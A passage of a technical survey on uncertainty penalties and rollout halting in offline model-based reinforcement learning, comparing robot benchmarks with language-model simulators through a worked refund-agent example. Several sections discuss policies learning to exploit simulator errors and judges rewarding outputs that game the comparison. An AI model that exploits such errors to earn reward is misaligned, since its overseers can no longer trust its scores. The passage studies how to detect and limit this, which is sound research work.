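The MOReL experiments covered four simulated robots with five sets of recordings each. MOReL had the best average score in 12 of the 20 cases, against 5 for the next best method. The experiments also tested policies trained without any safeguard, using one set of recordings per robot. These policies at first did about as well as earlier offline methods, but on three of the four robots their performance could drop quickly after a few hundred updates. MOReL's learning stayed stable, and its return in the pessimistic simulator never substantially exceeded its real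 return. Its results still depended heavily on the quality of the recordings. On a four-legged robot, MOReL reached a return of 3,663 with recordings from a partly trained policy but only 1,001 with recordings of random movement.

A rollout can be halted without the low reward used in HALT. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the rollout and sets the reward to zero from then on. This deters the policy only if continuing would have earned a positive total reward. If the refund agent loses 0.1 points for every message it sends, halting lets it avoid further losses, so training could steer it toward unfamiliar states, where the rollout halts.

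### A choice between two actions

Suppose the shop fits three simulators to its logs. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken but gives no order number, and the agent can either ask for the number or issue the refund immediately. To simplify the arithmetic, assume each simulator predicts the conversation's final score directly, and let u be the largest difference between any two predictions.

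The logs contain many requests for an order number, so the three simulators predict similar scores for asking for one, at 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58. The logs contain no refunds without an order number. For that action, two simulators predict a quick refund and a happy customer, with scores of 1.00 and 0.90, while the third predicts an error message and a score of 0.20.

| Rule | Ask for the number | Refund at once | Choice |
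|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction, no penalty | 0.60 | 0.70 | Refund at once |
| Penalty with λ = 0.5 | 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.58 | 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.30 | Ask |
| Halt if u exceeds 0.3, with a score of −1 | 0.60 | −1.00 | Ask |

The penalty and the halt both prevent a mistake if the real refund system rejects commands without an order number, but they slow the agent unnecessarily if it accepts them. The penalty doesn't stop the agent from issuing the refund when λ is below about 0.13, and halting has no effect when its threshold is above 0.8.

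Both rules depend on the third simulator disagreeing with the other two. If it had predicted 0.95, u would be only 0.10. The halting rule would not trigger, and the penalty rule would choose the refund for any λ below about 5.8, even though the three simulators would all be wrong.

Penalties and halting differ more over a long rollout. Yu and colleagues point out that a penalty lets the policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. In the example, the penalty subtracts 0.40 for the doubtful refund, which later rewards could make up for, whereas halting removes all later rewards.

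### How much the penalty helped

Yu and colleagues tested several penalties on four tasks. In two, the robot had to do what the recordings showed. In the other two, the recordings showed running, but the robot had to jump while running or run at a 30-degree angle. The table gives average real returns over six training runs, with standard deviations.

| Penalty | Two-legged runner | Walker | Jumping | Running at an angle |
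|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| True error | 6,984 ± 148 | – | 3,819 ± 136 | – |

The penalty did not change the running robot's average score on its familiar task, but it made a very large difference when the robot had to run at an angle. The result for jumping is less clear than it looks. Scores without a penalty had a standard deviation of 5,625, so some runs must have gone well. MBPO, which MOPO extends, also has no penalty and averaged 2,971 on the jumping task.

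Penalising the true error, which requires access to the real dynamics, worked slightly worse on jumping than penalising MOPO's own estimate, so a more accurate u does not always give a better policy. Even with a penalty, the policy failed when the task was too far from its data. In tests by Yu and colleagues, MOPO nearly matched the best recorded attempt at a 45-degree turn but failed at 60 and 90 degrees.

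### Whether the penalty is large where the error is large

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how closely different versions of u track the model's error. In one test, they applied the models to recordings from policies that had not supplied the training data. In the other, which was closer to actual use, they trained policies in the simulator without a penalty, kept the five whose simulated returns most exceeded their real ones, and replayed each simulated step in the real environment. The table gives rank correlations between u and the true error, where 1 means that u orders the errors perfectly.

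| Version of u | Runner, other recordings | Runner, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Every measure became less reliable on the runner when the policy had learned to exploit the simulator, though the measures stayed reliable on the one-legged hopper. A developer who checks an uncertainty signal only on ordinary recordings may therefore overestimate how reliable it will be during training. Two other measures from earlier research did far worse, with correlations of 0.13 or less on the runner in both tests.

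The proof assumes that u exceeds the error everywhere, which even a high correlation doesn't guarantee. With a correlation of 0.6, u can be low and the error high at many steps, and a policy has the most to gain from finding those steps. Lu and colleagues also found that the measures can give low uncertainty to states far from the recordings.

### Setting the strength of the penalty

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) varied λ for ANYmal D, a four-legged walking robot. Their simulator had five prediction heads on a shared network, and u was the variance of the heads' mean predictions. When the simulator ran on its own output, u rose along with the prediction error.

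The usable range of λ was narrow. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the simulator but failed on what the paper calls real dynamics, where the robot collided with things or didn't walk at all. With λ at 2.0 or above, the robot stood still or made small, useless movements. At λ = 1.0, the simulated reward rose steadily, the uncertainty stayed under control, and the robot walked well.

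Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, repeated the experiment with their own simulator for the same robot and tested the policies in a physics simulation. The gap between predicted and actual return shrank as λ increased, which supports the claim that the penalty counters exploitation. However, a small gap doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the return of a robot that stands still is also easy to predict.

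Finding the right λ is hard without trying policies in the real world, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Benechehab and colleagues note that, in practice, offline methods still get some real trials for evaluation. A value that works on one task may also fail on another because, as *UNIQ* (2026) notes, the scale of ensemble disagreement depends on the task. *Puzzle it Out* (2026) leaves the reward unchanged and trains less often on uncertain simulated data, arguing that a penalty makes matters worse if the model already underestimates the reward. Under this method, the policy learns less from doubtful successes, but nothing discourages it from seeking them.

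### Edge-of-reach states

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) dispute the usual explanation of why penalties help. MOPO and similar methods simulate only a few steps and then rely on a learned estimate of the value of the last state. Training corrects the estimate for a state only if the policy acts from that state. Sims and colleagues define *edge-of-reach* states as those so far from the recordings that a rollout can reach them only on its final step. Training never corrects the estimated values of these states, but those values affect the estimates for every state that leads to them.

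For example, suppose each rollout adds five messages to a logged conversation, and the customer can't threaten legal action before the fifth. The refund agent never answers such a threat in training, so its estimate of the reward that follows one is arbitrary. If that estimate is too high, the agent learns to provoke threats. The error then spreads to its estimates for earlier messages, even if the simulated customer is perfectly realistic.

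Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned simulator with the true dynamics, which made model error and every uncertainty penalty zero. Scores fell by more than 80 per cent on five of nine benchmark datasets, though policies should have improved if model error were the whole problem. On one walking task, the score dropped from 87.7 to 7.2, where 100 is expert performance.

Two further results support their account. In a simple task of moving around a two-dimensional plane, again with perfect dynamics, the method failed when rollouts were 10 steps long instead of the full 30. Correcting the value estimates only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states in training, fixed this. On a benchmark task where value estimates exploded, the simulated rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the real ones. They would have had to be around 100 million to explain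 the explosion.

Sims and colleagues conclude that penalties on these benchmarks work largely by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be high far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states are also common. Their method, RAVL, trains an ensemble of value estimates and uses the lowest. It scored between 76 and 109 on the nine datasets with perfect dynamics. RAVL is still pessimistic, but about estimates of value rather than predictions of the next state.

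Model exploitation can still be a problem. Sims and colleagues note that learned models for these benchmarks are very accurate, and that model exploitation and the edge-of-reach problem may occur together elsewhere. In the ANYmal experiment, policies trained with weak penalties earned high rewards in the simulator but failed outside it. Edge-of-reach states alone would not produce that pattern, so the robot results are better evidence that penalties can counter a simulator's errors.

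The dispute matters for language-model agents because some training methods score only complete conversations and never estimate the value of an unfinished one, so they have no edge-of-reach states. With those methods, a penalty could help only by countering errors in the simulator or judge, and it may help less than it did on robot benchmarks.

### Long rollouts without a penalty

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) remove the penalty and make the rollouts much longer. Their method, NEUBAY, treats each model in an ensemble of 100 as a possible version of the real world. It picks one model for each rollout and uses it throughout. The policy has a memory of the rollout so far, so it can learn to recognise which world it is in and adapt. Training maximises the average return over the possible worlds.

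Ni and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a choice between two slot machines. The recorded data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. A policy trained with a large enough penalty never tries the second machine. NEUBAY's policy tries it briefly and then keeps to whichever machine pays better. This policy loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains much more if that machine is far better.

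NEUBAY still uses ensemble disagreement, but only to decide when to stop a rollout. A rollout ends when disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recordings. The method then uses the estimated value of the last state, so stopping adds no penalty. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of rollouts lasted at least 64 steps, and in some tasks at least 512.

Long rollouts reduce the reliance on value estimates that Sims and colleagues criticise. With γ = 0.99, the value estimate at the end of a five-step rollout has a weight of 0.95. After 200 steps, its weight is 0.13, and simulated rewards make up most of the total. Longer rollouts only help if the simulated rewards stay accurate, so NEUBAY needs a cutoff.

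On 12 benchmark datasets for simulated walking and running, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, close to the best pessimistic method's 83.6. Adding a small penalty barely changed the average (79.8 with λ = 0.04 and 80.4 with λ = 0.2), while larger penalties reduced it to 73.1 and 57.4. Stopping rollouts earlier did more harm. The average fell to 45.1 when the halting threshold was set so that 1 per cent of the recorded transitions exceeded it, and to 22.5 when 10 per cent did. An over-cautious halting rule can therefore greatly reduce performance if the method has to estimate the value of the rest of the rollout.

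Penalties helped on some tasks, which the averages don't show. On one hopping dataset, adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY also did poorly on maze tasks, averaging 28.8 against 64.9 for the best pessimistic model-based method. It did best when the recordings were of low quality or covered a moderate range of behaviour, and was weaker when they covered a narrow range. Researchers chose some settings for NEUBAY and many of its competitors by testing policies in the real environment, so the comparison doesn't show which approach a developer could use safely with recordings alone.

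### Stopping early while fitting the simulator

Zymla and colleagues use uncertainty earlier, when they fit the simulator itself. They train the model by having it predict up to 32 steps ahead from its own output and comparing the predictions with the recordings. Early in training, the later predictions are too poor to be of much use, so they stop each training rollout once the ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold, with a minimum of four steps. Rollouts become longer as the model improves.

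On data from the ANYmal robot, this method matched the accuracy of fixed 32-step training with 72 per cent less rollout computation, and gave smaller errors on 160-step predictions. In policy training, Zymla and colleagues saw no clear difference between the simulator fitted this way and the one fitted with fixed-length rollouts.

They then recorded the rollout lengths from a successful run and repeated the training with the same lengths but no uncertainty signal. The resulting simulator was just as accurate. The benefit came from starting with short rollouts and gradually lengthening them, and the disagreement signal was one way of finding a good schedule. MOPO's ablation has no equivalent control, such as a penalty of the same average size applied to randomly chosen steps. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from identifying the simulator's errors and how much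 from making training more cautious.

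## What has to change when the simulator's output is text?

MOPO and MOReL predict a robot's next state as a short list of numbers, so we can calculate the distance between two predictions, or the mean and spread of several. A language model produces text, which we can't average in the same way. For example, a confirmation and an error message have no meaningful average. The model also divides its probability among many wordings of the same event.

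| Ingredient | Robot simulator | Text simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between predictions | Straight-line distance between lists of numbers | Word overlap, embeddings, groups of meaning, rewards or structured fields |
| Ensemble | Networks with different random starts, fitted to the same recordings | Repeated samples, fine-tuned copies of one model, or models from different companies |
| Known region | States and actions close to the recordings | Unclear, because developers rarely have the pretraining text |
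| Bound on the error | A penalty at least as large as the error, by assumption | The same assumption, with more ways to fail |

### Measuring how far apart two replies are

Suppose two simulators each answer the agent's refund command, and the first writes "We approved your refund of £40." We could measure how similar the second reply is by word overlap, which is the number of distinct words the two replies share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. If the second simulator writes "The £40 is on its way back to your card", it describes the same event, but the overlap is 0.14. "We approved your refund of £400" would score 0.71, and "We have not approved your refund of £40" would score 0.75. A penalty for low word overlap would therefore be largest for the harmless rewording and smallest for the refusal.

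An *embedding* model turns a whole text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This restores a numerical distance, usually one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) tested this distance as a training signal. Language models learned to predict the next state in household tasks (ALFWorld) and customer service (τ²-Bench), and received a reward of 1 when the prediction's embedding was close enough to that of the real next state. Other versions learned to reproduce the exact wording, or used a large language model to judge the match. The table gives the trained models' success rates at carrying out the tasks.

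| Training signal | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Correct format only | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| Exact wording | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Judge, score from 0 to 1 | 3.6% | 33.7% |
| Judge, pass or fail | 14.5% | 31.3% |
| Embedding distance | 32.6% | 38.8% |

Embedding distance was clearly the best signal. Rewards from the pass-or-fail judge worked no better than rewards for correct formatting alone, and the paper reports that judges sometimes rewarded predictions that gamed the comparison. Training on exact wording did worse than no training, although that version also left out the reasoning step before each prediction.

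These comparisons were all between a prediction and the true next state. An ensemble penalty has no true state, so it has to compare predictions with each other. An embedding also summarises the whole text, so one changed digit in a long page may barely alter it. If the developers set a threshold for "close enough", replies offering refunds of £40 and £400 could count as the same.

Developers can instead group replies that mean the same thing and measure how evenly the replies are spread across the groups, which is the idea behind semantic entropy. Grouping handles rewording well, but someone has to decide which differences matter, for example that the amount in a refund confirmation matters but the apology doesn't. Grouping also ignores the size of a difference, so it treats a £41 refund and a refusal as equally different from a £40 refund. If a language model does the grouping, its mistakes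 affect the penalty.

In the lower-bound proof, an error counts only if it changes the value of what follows, so the developers could ignore the wording and compare rewards directly. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) likewise argues that accurate prediction and good decisions are different goals. It builds training targets from the agent's own statements of what it understands and what remains uncertain, and finds that training on these works better than training on the next observation. But comparing rewards for a single step can miss errors that matter later, such as the simulator failing to record a confirmed refund. Many tasks also give no reward until the end, so the developers would have to compare whole rollouts.

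With a structured state, the simulator would fill in fields such as order status, amount and delivery date. Developers could compare its predictions field by field and would see the missing record immediately. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) uses a partly structured state. Its model writes its estimate of the current state as short, separate claims, each with a verbal probability from an ordered scale. Developers could compare two such lists claim by claim, though *Agent-BRACE* uses them only to guide the agent's actions.

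Structured comparison misses errors in any field that nobody listed. *From Word to World* points out that the true state of a text environment is richer than the description the agent sees. For a refund system, the important fields are easy to list, so comparing them is probably the best choice. A customer's messages have no such list, so grouping them by meaning is more practical.

### A trial with discrete states

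Structured fields are mostly discrete; for example, an order is either refunded or not. In *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) tried MOPO on a discrete problem, a simulator of patients with sepsis. The state is a set of vital signs at levels such as low, normal and high, and each action is one of eight combinations of three treatments. The policy can't see the patient's glucose level or diabetes status. As the team had expected, MOPO did not seem to perform well in initial experiments.

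They replaced it with a simpler method, P-MDP, which fits several tables of transition probabilities to portions of the data. A randomly chosen table supplies each simulated step, much as a random ensemble member does in MOPO. But the penalty depends only on how often the data contain the state and action. It is proportional to

u(s, a) = √(2 log(1/δ) / N(s, a)),

where N(s, a) is that count and δ is a small error probability chosen in advance. With a hundred times as many examples, the penalty is ten times smaller. Disagreement among the tables plays no part in it.

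Nie and colleagues describe P-MDP as often the best method on this task. However, when they compare each method's best policy, P-MDP scores 2.82, while BCQ, which uses no simulator and stays close to the recorded actions, scores 7.86. They report no score for MOPO in this comparison. The study is therefore only weak evidence that MOPO fails with discrete states, and P-MDP's results provide no evidence about disagreement as a signal.

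A count-based penalty can't work on raw text, because almost no conversation occurs twice and nearly every count would be 0 or 1. It becomes usable once the developers reduce each conversation to a few fields. The shop could then count the refund commands in its logs and might find 9,000 with an order number and none without one, a gap it can detect without an ensemble.

### Ensemble members with a shared base

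The members of a robot ensemble learn only from the recordings, so little makes them agree on situations the recordings don't cover. The members of a language-model ensemble are less independent. If the shop fine-tunes five copies of one model on its logs, the copies share everything the model learned in pretraining. Five samples from one model aren't separate members at all, because they are drawn from the same probability distribution. Models from different companies are more independent, but they learn from much of the same text.

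In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied an ensemble with a shared base in a simulation of a robot pushing a block. All three predictors received images through the same frozen, pretrained network. When the floor became slippery, relative to normal levels, prediction error rose to 2.79 times and disagreement fell to 0.77 times. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2 per cent of the slippery rollouts, compared with 5 per cent when nothing had changed. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block, raised disagreement by 13 per cent.

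The pretrained network captured useful information about the slippery floor, but the predictors did not use the block's motion. When Khan and Šiljak removed all motion from the recent images, the predictors' one-step error changed by at most a few per cent. In the training data the block moved only while the robot was pushing it, so its motion added almost nothing to what the current image and action already showed. All three predictors learned to predict without it, and different random starts would not have changed that.

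The experiment had only three briefly trained predictors and one task, and images may differ from text. But the same thing could easily happen in the refund case. Suppose the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. Five copies fine-tuned on the old logs would all approve a refund on day 20, since the conversation contains nothing unusual that would make their outputs differ.

### What counts as unfamiliar

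Ensemble disagreement is an indirect way to find out whether a state is far from the data. Developers who have the data can measure the distance itself. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *SUMO*, join the state, action and predicted next state into one list of numbers and find its near neighbours in the recordings. The uncertainty is

u = log(1 + distance to the k-th nearest recorded transition).

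This quantity can serve as a penalty or as a reason to halt. For halting, Qiao and colleagues compute it for every recorded transition by comparing that transition with the others, and use the largest value as the threshold. Multiplying the threshold by a constant makes the method more or less cautious.

A series of steps can be unrealistic even if each step looks plausible, so Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare short stretches of a rollout with stretches of the recordings. They train a network to map adjacent stretches of the same recording to similar vectors. If a simulated stretch's vector is too far from the closest recorded ones, they discard the latest step and end the rollout, without applying a penalty. On a simulated two-legged runner, this distance correlated at 0.94 with the rollout's error, compared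 with 0.31 for ensemble disagreement. With a tenth of the usual data, the method raised the policy's score from about 67 to 88, close to the 93 the policy reached with all the data and no simulator.

The correlation of 0.94 may overstate how well the measure picks out bad rollouts, because both the distance and the error grow as a rollout gets longer. In the block-pushing experiment, Khan and Šiljak found that counting steps ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. A fairer test would compare rollouts of the same length.

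Nearest-neighbour methods could work for a simulator fine-tuned on the shop's 50,000 logged conversations, given a suitable measure of distance. An embedding might place a refund command without an order number close to the many commands that have one, so the developers would again need fields that show whether the number is present.

With a prompted model, it is unclear what counts as "unfamiliar". Its developers rarely publish the training text, so the shop can't search it for similar situations. Distance from the shop's own logs doesn't measure how unfamiliar a situation is to the model, because a situation missing from the logs may be common in the pretraining text. That text could include manuals explaining how refund systems handle a missing order number. A penalty based on the logs would then discourage accurate simulations.

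The opposite case is more dangerous. Refund policies of 30 days are presumably common in online text, so a simulated refund on day 20 would look familiar even if the shop allows only 14 days. The simulator needs to get this shop's rule right, and a large amount of text about other shops may make it more confident in the wrong answer.

The probability a model assigns to a text measures how closely the text resembles what the model has learned. It doesn't work as a substitute for distance on simulated messages, because a model tends to assign high probability to its own output whether or not the output is true. It is a useful check against real messages, however. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) used a related measure, *perplexity*, on messages from real users. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is, on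 average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely next tokens. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on real conversations reduced its perplexity from 7.43 to 4.22.

### Six refunds and four refusals

With a good way to compare replies, the developers still have to interpret the differences. Suppose the customer has no order number, and the agent can either issue a refund at once or offer store credit. The developers run the simulator ten times for each action. Store credit earns a reward of 0.5 every time. The refund command succeeds six times, for a reward of 1, and fails four times, for a reward of 0.

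The refund has an average reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49. With λ = 1, its penalised value is 0.6 − 0.49 = 0.11, so the agent offers store credit. The agent makes the same choice for any λ above about 0.2.

If the simulator lacks information about the shop's rule, this caution makes sense. The real system may always refuse a command without an order number, and six simulated successes are no evidence that it doesn't. But the real outcome might instead vary, for example because the system runs a fraud check that 60 per cent of such requests pass. Then the refund is worth 0.6 on average, and the shop loses 0.1 points per conversation by avoiding it.

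Drawing more samples doesn't distinguish the two explanations. With 1,000 samples, the developers would know the simulator's average precisely, but the standard deviation of individual outcomes would still be about 0.49. Sampling measures only the simulator's probabilities, so it cannot show whether they match those of the shop's system.

The penalty also depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose the outcome depends on a single word, and the simulator outputs "approved" with probability 0.6 at temperature 1.0. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises that probability to 0.98. The refund's penalised value then rises from 0.11 to about 0.85, and the agent now prefers it, although the model itself has not changed. MOPO has no such setting, because it takes the spread directly from the network's output.

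### Separating chance from missing knowledge

Several models can provide information that one model can't. Suppose three simulators give the refund a success probability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If the developers choose a simulator at random for each sample, they again see about six refunds in ten. The total variance of the reward splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + variance of pₘ,

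where pₘ is the success probability in model m and p̄ is their average. The part within the models is (0.09 + 0.24 + 0.21)/3 = 0.18, and the part between them is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06. Together they make 0.24. If the penalty uses only the variation between models, its size is √0.06 = 0.24 and the refund's penalised value is 0.36.

| Success probabilities | Variance within models | Variance between models | Value after penalising only the variation between models |
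|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

All three sets of models would produce the same mix of six refunds and four refusals, so penalising all the variation would give each set a value of 0.11. Penalising only the variation between models favours the refund when the models agree on how likely it is and strongly discourages it when they disagree.

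The variance within models can reflect missing knowledge as well as chance, so the variance between models doesn't capture all of the missing knowledge. A model may output 0.6 because its training text describes some systems that accept such commands and others that reject them. Its samples then vary because it lacks information about this shop. If all three models learned from the same mixed text, they may all output 0.6, and the variance between them is then zero even though all three lack that information.

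Variation can also come from facts that are already settled but missing from the conversation. The kettle arrived either 12 or 45 days ago, and the simulator may invent a different date in each sample. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, point out that variation across simulated futures can mix uncertainty about the present with chance in what happens next. A penalty would only discourage the refund, even though the agent could remove the uncertainty by looking up the order.

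Kumar and colleagues let an agent ask directly what is known about the current state, such as where an object might be, and found that this improved its performance in text games. They wrote the rules for tracking that information by hand, so the result shows that the information helps, but not that a language model can supply it reliably. They also warn that samples can miss rare outcomes. Ten samples will miss a one-in-twenty outcome about 60 per cent of the time.

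### Ten identical mistakes

Suppose all ten samples show a successful refund, but the real system always refuses. The average reward is 1 and the standard deviation is 0, so the penalised value stays at 1 for every λ, even though the simulator's error is as large as it can be.

Simulated users are especially prone to this lack of variation. Suh and colleagues describe language models playing users as nearly deterministic, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. They trained an assistant against such a simulator, and language-model judges' scores for its conversations with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But 283 people in a separate study preferred its answers to the untrained assistant's only 50.6 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

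Training against a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages raised that figure to 58.1 per cent. The two training runs used the same judges and the same starting assistant, so the simulator probably caused the difference. Suh and colleagues did not test an uncertainty penalty, but one based on repeated samples would probably have detected little, as with *LOGIGEN*'s low-temperature customer.

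### What happens to the lower bound

MOPO's lower bound requires the penalty to cover the simulator's error. The refund example has only one step, and rewards run from 0 to 1. If the simulator's probabilities differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of D, its average reward is too high by at most D. With λ = 1, the penalised value is therefore a lower bound on the true average reward whenever u is at least D. The table compares u with D, using the standard deviation of all outcomes as u for one model and the standard deviation between models as u for three models.

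| Simulated refunds | Real system | D | u | Penalised value | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, six in ten | Pays 60% of the time | 0 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| One model, six in ten | Always refuses | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Three models: 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | Pays 60% of the time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Three models: 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | Always refuses | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0 |
| One model, ten in ten | Always refuses | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

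When the real system gives a reward 60 per cent of the time, the lower bound holds but is needlessly low. MOPO's second guarantee, that the trained policy is nearly as good as any alternative with a small penalty, becomes useless for the same reason. It allows a loss of 2λu, which for the single model is 0.98, almost the full range of the reward.

When the real system always refuses, u is too small and the lower bound fails. The single model's penalty falls short by 0.11, and the three models' penalty by 0.36. Ignoring the variation within models therefore makes the agent less conservative, but less safe if that variation came from missing knowledge. A larger λ could fix both cases. It can't fix ten identical mistakes, because u is then zero and so is the penalty, whatever the value of λ.

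Other assumptions of the proof can fail even when u is low. If the delivery date decides the outcome but is missing from the simulator's input, the state doesn't contain everything that affects what happens next. The reward can also be wrong. The simulator might correctly predict a polite refusal in all ten samples, and a judge might mistake the politeness for success each time. The agent would then learn the wrong behaviour even though the simulator is accurate and its samples agree.

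### Disagreement as a reason to explore

An agent that can act in the real environment may treat disagreement as a bonus instead of a penalty. Khan and Šiljak cite Plan2Explore, which steers a policy towards states where its models disagree, because visiting those states should provide the most information.

In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) use the same idea in an agent that learns simple video games. The agent maintains 20 candidate sets of rules, written as programs, and a language model helps estimate how well each fits the advice of earlier players. Before touching a yellow object, for example, the agent checks how much the candidates disagree about what will happen. It is more likely to try the experiment if they disagree more or if it expects the experiment to help it win. The result then counts against the candidates that predicted it badly.

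Whether to penalize or reward disagreement depends on whether the agent can safely check the real outcome. In offline training, no real outcome corrects the simulator, so an agent with a disagreement bonus would only collect invented results. The shop's developers, however, could use a test account to issue a refund command without an order number, and one attempt might show what thousands of simulated conversations cannot: how the real system responds.

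Researchers have not yet developed either use very far for simulated users. For future work on distribution shift, Suh and colleagues suggest an uncertainty-aware user simulator, short rollouts that branch from real conversations, and regular retraining on new conversations. Retraining requires collecting more human conversations, which simulation was supposed to avoid, so they suggest mixing occasional new data with simulated practice. Disagreement between simulators could help researchers choose which conversations to collect, provided the simulators disagree where they are wrong.

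## Does disagreement among samples from one model reveal its errors?

The easiest way to look for a simulator's errors is to run it several times on the same input and check whether the outputs differ in meaning. In question answering, this finds many errors but misses those that the model repeats every time. A policy in training is most likely to learn to exploit these repeated errors, because doing so reliably earns reward.

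### How semantic entropy works

*Semantic entropy* measures how widely a model's repeated answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to detect "confabulations", their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The calculation has three steps:

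1. Sample several answers to the same input. Farquhar and colleagues took ten at temperature 1 and changed only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other in that context. A language model checks this. The algorithm compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
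3. Compute the entropy H = −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the share of answers in group c.

H is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and ln M when all M answers differ in meaning. Another version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it and performs about equally well.

Suppose the refund agent issues a refund without an order number, and the developers sample five replies from the simulated refund system.

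| Sample | Reply | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We approved your refund of £40. | A |
| 2 | Your £40 refund has gone through. | A |
| 3 | Error: order number required. | B |
| 4 | Refund of £40 confirmed. | A |
| 5 | A colleague will review this request. | C |

The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95.

Entropy over exact wordings would be ln 5 = 1.61, because no two replies use the same words. It would still be 1.61 if all five confirmed the refund in different words, whereas semantic entropy would fall to 0. Five samples give a coarse measure, because H can take only seven values. The smallest above zero is 0.50, when four replies agree and one differs.

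### The cost of each simulated step

An ordinary rollout needs one model call per simulated step. In the example, the five replies take five calls, and grouping them takes another ten. Samples 2, 3 and 4 each need two entailment checks against group A, one in each direction, and sample 5 needs four, two each against groups A and B.

M samples need between 2(M − 1) checks, if they all agree, and M(M − 1), if they all differ. With ten samples, a step takes between 28 and 100 calls, including the ten that generate the samples, and a 20-step conversation takes between 560 and 2,000. The checks can run on a much smaller model than the simulator, and developers can skip the second direction when the first fails. Even so, generating ten samples instead of one multiplies the simulator's computation by ten.

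### How well it detects wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, including trivia, biology and arithmetic problems. They scored it by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. A classifier trained on labelled answers also scored 0.69, and did worse on datasets it hadn't been trained on.

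The way the algorithm grouped answers caused some of the mistakes. In one case, the model gave the year of an event in some answers and the full date in others. The algorithm put these in separate groups, so it wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

Later work also supports the method. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) grouped 20 sampled responses to each question and used the spread to adjust how confidently the final answer was worded. Of the three confidence signals it compared, semantic uncertainty improved calibration most on all three benchmarks, including when the adjustment came from a different dataset.

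### One set of weights

Ten samples from one model are not an ensemble in the sense that MOPO and MOReL use. Let x be the state and action, y the next state, D the training data and θ a model's weights. A prediction that takes account of every model consistent with the data is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

An ensemble draws several values of the weights θ, whereas repeated sampling keeps θ fixed and draws several outputs y. Two sets of weights can both fit the shop's logs even if one approves every refund request without an order number and the other rejects them all. Samples from one don't reveal that the other exists. In the variance calculation for three simulators, repeated samples from one simulator estimate only the variance within that model.

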